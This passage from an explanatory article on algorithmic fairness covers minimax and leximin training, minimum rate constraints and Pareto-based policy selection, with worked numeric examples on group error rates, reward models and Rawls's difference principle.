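1. Give each group a weight, such as its share of the population.
2. Train the model that minimises q_A × e_A + q_B × e_B, where q_A and q_B are the weights.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its error), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The group with the higher error gains weight, and η (eta) controls how fast.
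4. Go back to step 2. After many rounds, make each decision with a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

The table shows the loop choosing among the four example models, with η at 5.

| Round | Weight on B | Model chosen | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Model 3 | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 42% | Model 3 | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 67% | Model 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 72% | Model 2 | 10% | 15% |

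From round 3 on, the loop always chooses Model 2, and B's weight keeps rising because B still has the higher error.

If we add Model 5, with errors of 20% for A and 10% for B, the loop selects it in round 3. This makes A the worse-off group, so A's weight rises and the loop selects Model 2 for the next two rounds before the cycle repeats. In the long run, the loop converges to the same mixture of Models 2 and 5 as before, with an error of 13.3% for both groups. This closes the gap between them, although the developer's only aim was to minimize the error of the worst-off group.

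*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) also searches through group weights to find the point on the Pareto frontier where the worst-off group's error is smallest. This can work because, under the paper's conditions, every point on the frontier minimises some weighted sum of the groups' errors. Diana and colleagues applied their version of minimax to several datasets and found cases where it was much better than equalising the groups' errors. Their version can also target false positives or false negatives instead of overall error. BADR, the 2026 method that Tanji and colleagues tested on employment data, adjusts group weights too, but it can target any measure of unfairness.

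Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves almost no training error for minimax or other fairness methods to correct. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem in group distributionally robust optimisation, which is minimax training with groups defined in advance. They added stronger regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by ending the training early. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

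Gains of that size aren't guaranteed. In chest X-ray experiments by Zhang and colleagues, methods with the same aim did no better than training on balanced data.

### Gains that maximin ignores

As B's weight approaches one, A's errors stop affecting training. Model 2 is right for 90% of A and 85% of B. Suppose the developer could also choose Model 7, which is right for 86% of A and the same 85% of B. Minimax ranks the two models equally because the worst-off group has the same accuracy under both, even though Model 7 makes 32 more mistakes about A in every 1,000 people and is no more accurate for B.

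*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), which applies Rawls's idea to search engines and recommendation systems, gives this as the reason researchers often use leximin instead. Leximin breaks the tie at 85% in favour of Model 2, which is better for A.

A developer can get the same result by training in two stages. The first finds the lowest achievable error for the worst-off group, here 15%. The second minimises A's error without letting B's rise above 15%. Letting B's error rise slightly, say to 15.1%, is often sensible, because the first stage gives only an estimate and a tiny loss for B might allow a large gain for A. Two simpler options are to keep at least a small weight on A throughout the loop, or to discard any model that another model beats for one group and at least matches for the other.

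### Users who want different answers

The same approach could apply to training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. If there is one reward model for everybody, a large group of users can outweigh a small one, as it does in mean accuracy.

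Suppose group A, 80% of users, mostly likes short answers and group B mostly likes long ones. A maximin version would use a separate reward model for each group and give more weight to whichever group is less satisfied.

| Style of answer | Satisfied users in A | Satisfied users in B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Medium | 75% | 65% | 73% |
| Long | 45% | 85% | 53% |

A developer who maximises the mean chooses short answers, and one who uses maximin chooses medium ones. If the chatbot could infer each user's preferred style from the conversation, it could satisfy 90% of A and 85% of B, and nobody would have to give anything up.

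It's harder to identify the worst-off group here than in classification. Choices between two answers show which one a person prefers, but not how satisfied the person is with either. Adding ten points to every reward for group B wouldn't change any of its predicted choices, but it could make B look like the most satisfied group instead of the least. The developer needs a common scale, such as the share of each group that prefers the new model's answers to an older model's. But this scale can make a group that the older model already served well look badly served, because that group has little left to gain.

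### Minimum standards

Maximin gives priority to the worst-off group even if that group already does well. A sufficientarian instead wants every group to have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level of some benefit, such as recall, precision or the rate of favourable decisions.

Suppose the developer of the four models sets a floor for accuracy and then picks the highest mean among the models that pass.

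| Minimum accuracy for each group | Models that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1, 2 and 3 | Model 3 |
| 80% | 2 | Model 2 |
| 90% | None | None |

When the floor rises from 75% to 80%, group A loses seven points and group B gains nine, so which group benefits depends on where the floor is set.

Neither floor leads to Model 1, and no other floor would, because a model that is a Pareto improvement on another passes every floor that the other passes and has a higher mean. A limit on the gap can rule out the better model, as the limit of 20 points did when it led to Model 1.

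With a 90% floor, the developer has to find better data or leave the model unused. This pushes the developer to improve the model, but it can also do harm. If doctors working without a model are right about 70% of patients in each group, rejecting Model 2 for missing the floor makes both groups worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum rates on the Adult census data, using separate cutoffs for each group. In their first example, they began by requiring equal rates of favourable decisions, and the advantaged group's rate fell steadily as the rule became stricter. When they required a minimum rate instead, raising it increased the disadvantaged group's rate until it matched the other group's, and then both rates increased together.

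The second example used the true negative rate, the share of people without high incomes whom the model classified correctly. Requiring equality tended to lower this rate for the advantaged group. Raising a minimum rate brought the disadvantaged group up to nearly the same level as the advantaged group, and the difference then stayed close to zero. Both examples show results on the training data because the charts for new data would have been less clear. They are therefore better as illustrations of how a minimum works than as predictions of what it would achieve in use.

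They also compared ways of helping women, who got favourable decisions much less often than men when there was no rule.

| Rule | Rate for women | Rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parity | Rises | Falls to the same level |
| Full levelling up | Rises to the men's original level | Unchanged |
| Partial levelling up | Rises to the level under standard parity | Unchanged |

Only standard parity reduced accuracy for men. Partial levelling up gave women the same rate as standard parity did and kept more overall accuracy, but it left a gap between women and men. Full levelling up removed the gap but reduced overall accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't say which is better, because they think that depends on the use and shouldn't be settled by mathematical convenience.

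A floor can still go wrong if it applies to the wrong quantity. More than 75% of the people in the Adult data don't have high incomes, so pushing the rate of favourable decisions towards 100% made the model much less accurate. In lending, that would mean loans for people who can't repay them. A hospital could meet any floor for recall by referring every patient for a scan. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept more false positives for disadvantaged groups and want organisations to pay for follow-up, such as more frequent cancer screening. An organisation that won't pay needs a limit on false positives as well as a floor for recall. In these examples, women's rate rose while men's stayed fixed, which a developer can't achieve without using group membership.

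### Choosing the fairest efficient policy

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, keep the aim of reducing unfairness but rule out levelling down. Citing the medical maxim "first do no harm", they first restrict the choice to the Pareto frontier and then pick the least unfair policy on it. In symbols, they minimise

unfairness of the policy,

among policies that maximise q × W_B + (1 − q) × W_A for some q between 0 and 1,

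where W_A and W_B are the groups' average gains from a treatment. The planner doesn't have to choose q and defend it, because the method tries the whole range of weights.

One of their examples shows why the first step matters. In a version with invented numbers, groups A and B have 100 members each, and there are 160 treatments. A treatment is worth 2 to a member of A and 1 to a member of B. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average gains.

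| Policy | Treated in A | Treated in B | Average gain in A | Average gain in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 100 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact equality, with as many treatments as possible | 50 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fairest policy on the frontier | 60 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Giving nobody treatment satisfies equality. Even the better of the two equal policies leaves ten treatments unused, and it is not on the frontier because ten more people in A could have them without making B worse off.

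Leximin would choose the same policy here. But Viviano and Bradic also allow other measures of unfairness, such as the difference in treatment rates, or how much people would gain by misreporting their group. The planner can add legal requirements by removing unlawful policies before finding the frontier.

Using the signed gap between groups instead of the absolute gap can change which model is chosen. One of their measures is W_A − W_B without the absolute value, so it keeps falling after the disadvantaged group, B, has overtaken A. If W_A and W_B stand for accuracy and Models 2, 3 and 5 are available, minimizing that measure selects Model 5, which is right for 80% of A and 90% of B. Minimizing the absolute gap selects Model 2 as the best single model.

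In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to air pollution. They ask which US coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide, when money is limited. They link the plants to health records for more than 2.2 million people on Medicare, and compare communities with high and low rates of eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

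A planner can't give a scrubber to only one group, because wind carries pollution from a single plant to many communities. Suppose there is money for one scrubber and the two groups of communities are the same size.

| Plant | Deaths prevented in poorer communities | Deaths prevented in richer communities |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 |
| Y | 18 | 20 |
| Z | 9 | 9 |

A planner who minimises the gap between the groups picks Z, and one who maximises lives saved picks X. Kim and colleagues would discard Z, which is worse than X and Y for both groups, and then pick Y because its gap is smaller than X's. Y prevents two fewer deaths than X in total but eight more in the poorer communities.

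Weighted sums can also miss part of the frontier, as *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose a new model, alongside Models 2 and 3, is right for 93% of A and 79% of B. Neither of the others beats it for both groups, so it is on the frontier, yet no choice of q selects it. The paper instead recommends minimising the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Here the ideal is 97% for A and 85% for B, the best that any of the three models achieves for each group. The new model falls short by four points for A and six for B, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 this rule selects it. The problem disappears if the developer can choose between models at random, because a mixture of Models 2 and 3 beats the new model for both groups.

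A more serious difficulty is how the two steps combine. Suppose the only options are Model 1, Model 3 and a Model 8 that is right for 56% of A and 76.5% of B. Model 3 beats Model 1 because both groups do better. Model 1 beats Model 8 because its gap is smaller (20 points against 20.5), and Model 8 beats Model 3 for the same reason (20.5 against 21). The preferences are therefore circular. Viviano and Bradic exclude such cases by assuming that a planner's preferences are consistent. Taking the steps in order also avoids the circle, since the first step removes Model 1. But the second step then chooses Model 8, which is 41 points less accurate than Model 3 for group A and half a point more accurate for group B.

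### Large losses for small gains

Maximin avoids that mistake, because Model 8 makes A the worst-off group. But it can impose large losses for a small gain. If group B were 2% of 1,000 people, switching from Model 3 to Model 2 would give A 69 fewer correct predictions and B about two more. Model 2 is still better under maximin, and would be even if B gained a tenth as much.

When a resource is scarce, maximizing the welfare of the worst-off can leave fewer people with enough. In an example from *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are forty units. Equal shares give everyone four units, so all ten die. Maximin also leads to equal shares if the planner measures welfare in units, because any other division gives the worst-off person less than four. A planner who wanted as many people as possible to have enough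 would give eight people five units each. A minimum of five units for everyone would be impossible to meet and would give no guidance about what to do instead.

A defender of maximin can reply that the example should measure survival rather than units, since four units are worth no more than none to someone who needs five. Somebody dies under every division, so maximin ranks all the divisions equally, while leximin favors a division that saves eight people. This reply answers the example but not the case of the 69 lost predictions, where the worst-off group does gain.

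Other replies accept the objection and weaken the rule. Diana and colleagues allow a developer to relax the minimax requirement in exchange for higher overall accuracy. Rigobon uses a formula that moves gradually from the mean to the maximum:

L = (1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λ × loss))

When λ is close to zero, L is close to the mean loss. As λ grows, L approaches the largest loss. If we apply the formula to group error rates and weight the groups by size, Model 3 has a lower L than Model 2 until λ reaches about 8.7. If B is only 2% of the population, Model 3 has the lower L until λ reaches about 27, so the ranking depends on how many people lose, unlike under maximin.

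Rigobon focuses on individuals instead of groups, so the groups don't have to be defined. As with alpha-fairness between individuals, λ then doesn't affect the ranking if predictions are simply right or wrong, but it can if losses vary in size, such as errors in a predicted price. In tests on several datasets, Rigobon found that more complex models could improve both the mean and the worst outcomes, so developers may be able to avoid some of these conflicts by changing the type of model.

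### Groups too small to measure

Protecting the worst-off group requires identifying it, which becomes difficult when developers consider combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example with three binary characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which combine to form 2,592 groups. A test set of 10,000 people would have an average of about four people per group.

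With so few people, chance alone can make a group look badly served. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for every group. If each group has four people in the test data, we should expect roughly 136 groups where the model is right for at most two of them. Minimax would give extra weight to groups that were just unlucky, and those groups would change with different test data.

One response is to give small groups less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss a rule by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's difference from the average by its share of the population, and requires the result to fall below a set tolerance. If a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data, the result is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that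 most need protection. The rule can also discourage collecting more data on a small group, since the same model would fail if the group made up a larger share of the data.

They suggest a floor that takes uncertainty into account. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, the likely range is roughly

m ± 1.64 × √(m × (1 − m) / n).

An "optimist" considers the model fair unless some group's whole range is below the floor, while a "pessimist" considers it fair only if every group's whole range is above the floor.

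Suppose a test on 200 members of group B finds that Model 3 is right for 76% of them, with a range of about 71% to 81%. The optimist then accepts Model 3 even with a floor of 80%, and the pessimist rejects it even with a floor of 75%. If the measured accuracy stayed at 76%, the optimist would need to test just over 300 people before rejecting the model at 80%, and the pessimist would need to test about 4,900 before accepting it at 75%.

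The choice between the optimist's and pessimist's tests determines who bears the risk of having too little data. The optimist's test may leave a badly served group unprotected because few of its members are in the data, while the pessimist's test may leave everyone without a good model. Himmelreich and colleagues report an experiment in which their measures encouraged developers to collect more data. The pessimist's test gives a clearer incentive to do this, since a smaller sample always makes the optimist's test easier to pass. With thousands of groups, some will also fail by chance, so either test would need a further correction.

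### One model or a whole society?

A rule that works well for each model separately may not help the group that is worst off across all the models that affect it. Suppose a lender and an employer each choose between two models, and the numbers measure the benefit to each group.

| | Lender | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal models | 10 for A, 4 for B | 4 for A, 10 for B | 14 for A, 14 for B |
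| Equal models | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 for A, 5 for B | 10 for A, 10 for B |

Both organisations follow maximin and choose their equal model, because it gives the worst-off group 5 rather than 4. Each group ends up with a total of 10, though both would have had 14 with the unequal models. Leximin gives the same result, as does requiring each model to give every group at least 5. Requiring each organisation to stay on its own Pareto frontier doesn't change this, because all four models are on their organisation's frontier.

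Minimax training can be based on Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that the principle lacks an aggregation property, so applying it locally isn't enough to make a society fair. A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that local application isn't enough.

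Rawls may not have meant the principle to apply to single decisions. According to an article from the Prindle Institute for Ethics (2026), his idea of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, courts, property law and economy. A bank's scoring model is at most a small part of that structure.

According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), people usually read the difference principle as leximin, but Rawls meant it to give priority to the average or total benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. This gives some support for using group averages. But the group a model serves worst may be wealthy, so it is not necessarily the least advantaged group in Rawls's sense.

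In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) argues that Rawls can still guide the design of a single system. Buijsman says a developer should find the most vulnerable group the system affects and use the fairness measure that makes the most difference to that group. For loans, where equal approval rates can lead to more defaults, Buijsman prefers a rule about how often people in each group get loans they can't afford. This approach requires developers to consider people's lives as well as the model's error rates, which makes them less likely to protect the wrong group.

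Aiming to protect the worst-off group doesn't solve the lender's problem. If only the lender switches to its unequal model, group A gets 15 in total and group B gets 9, which leaves B worse off than before. B gains only if the employer switches too, so a regulator who wants that outcome has to consider both models together.
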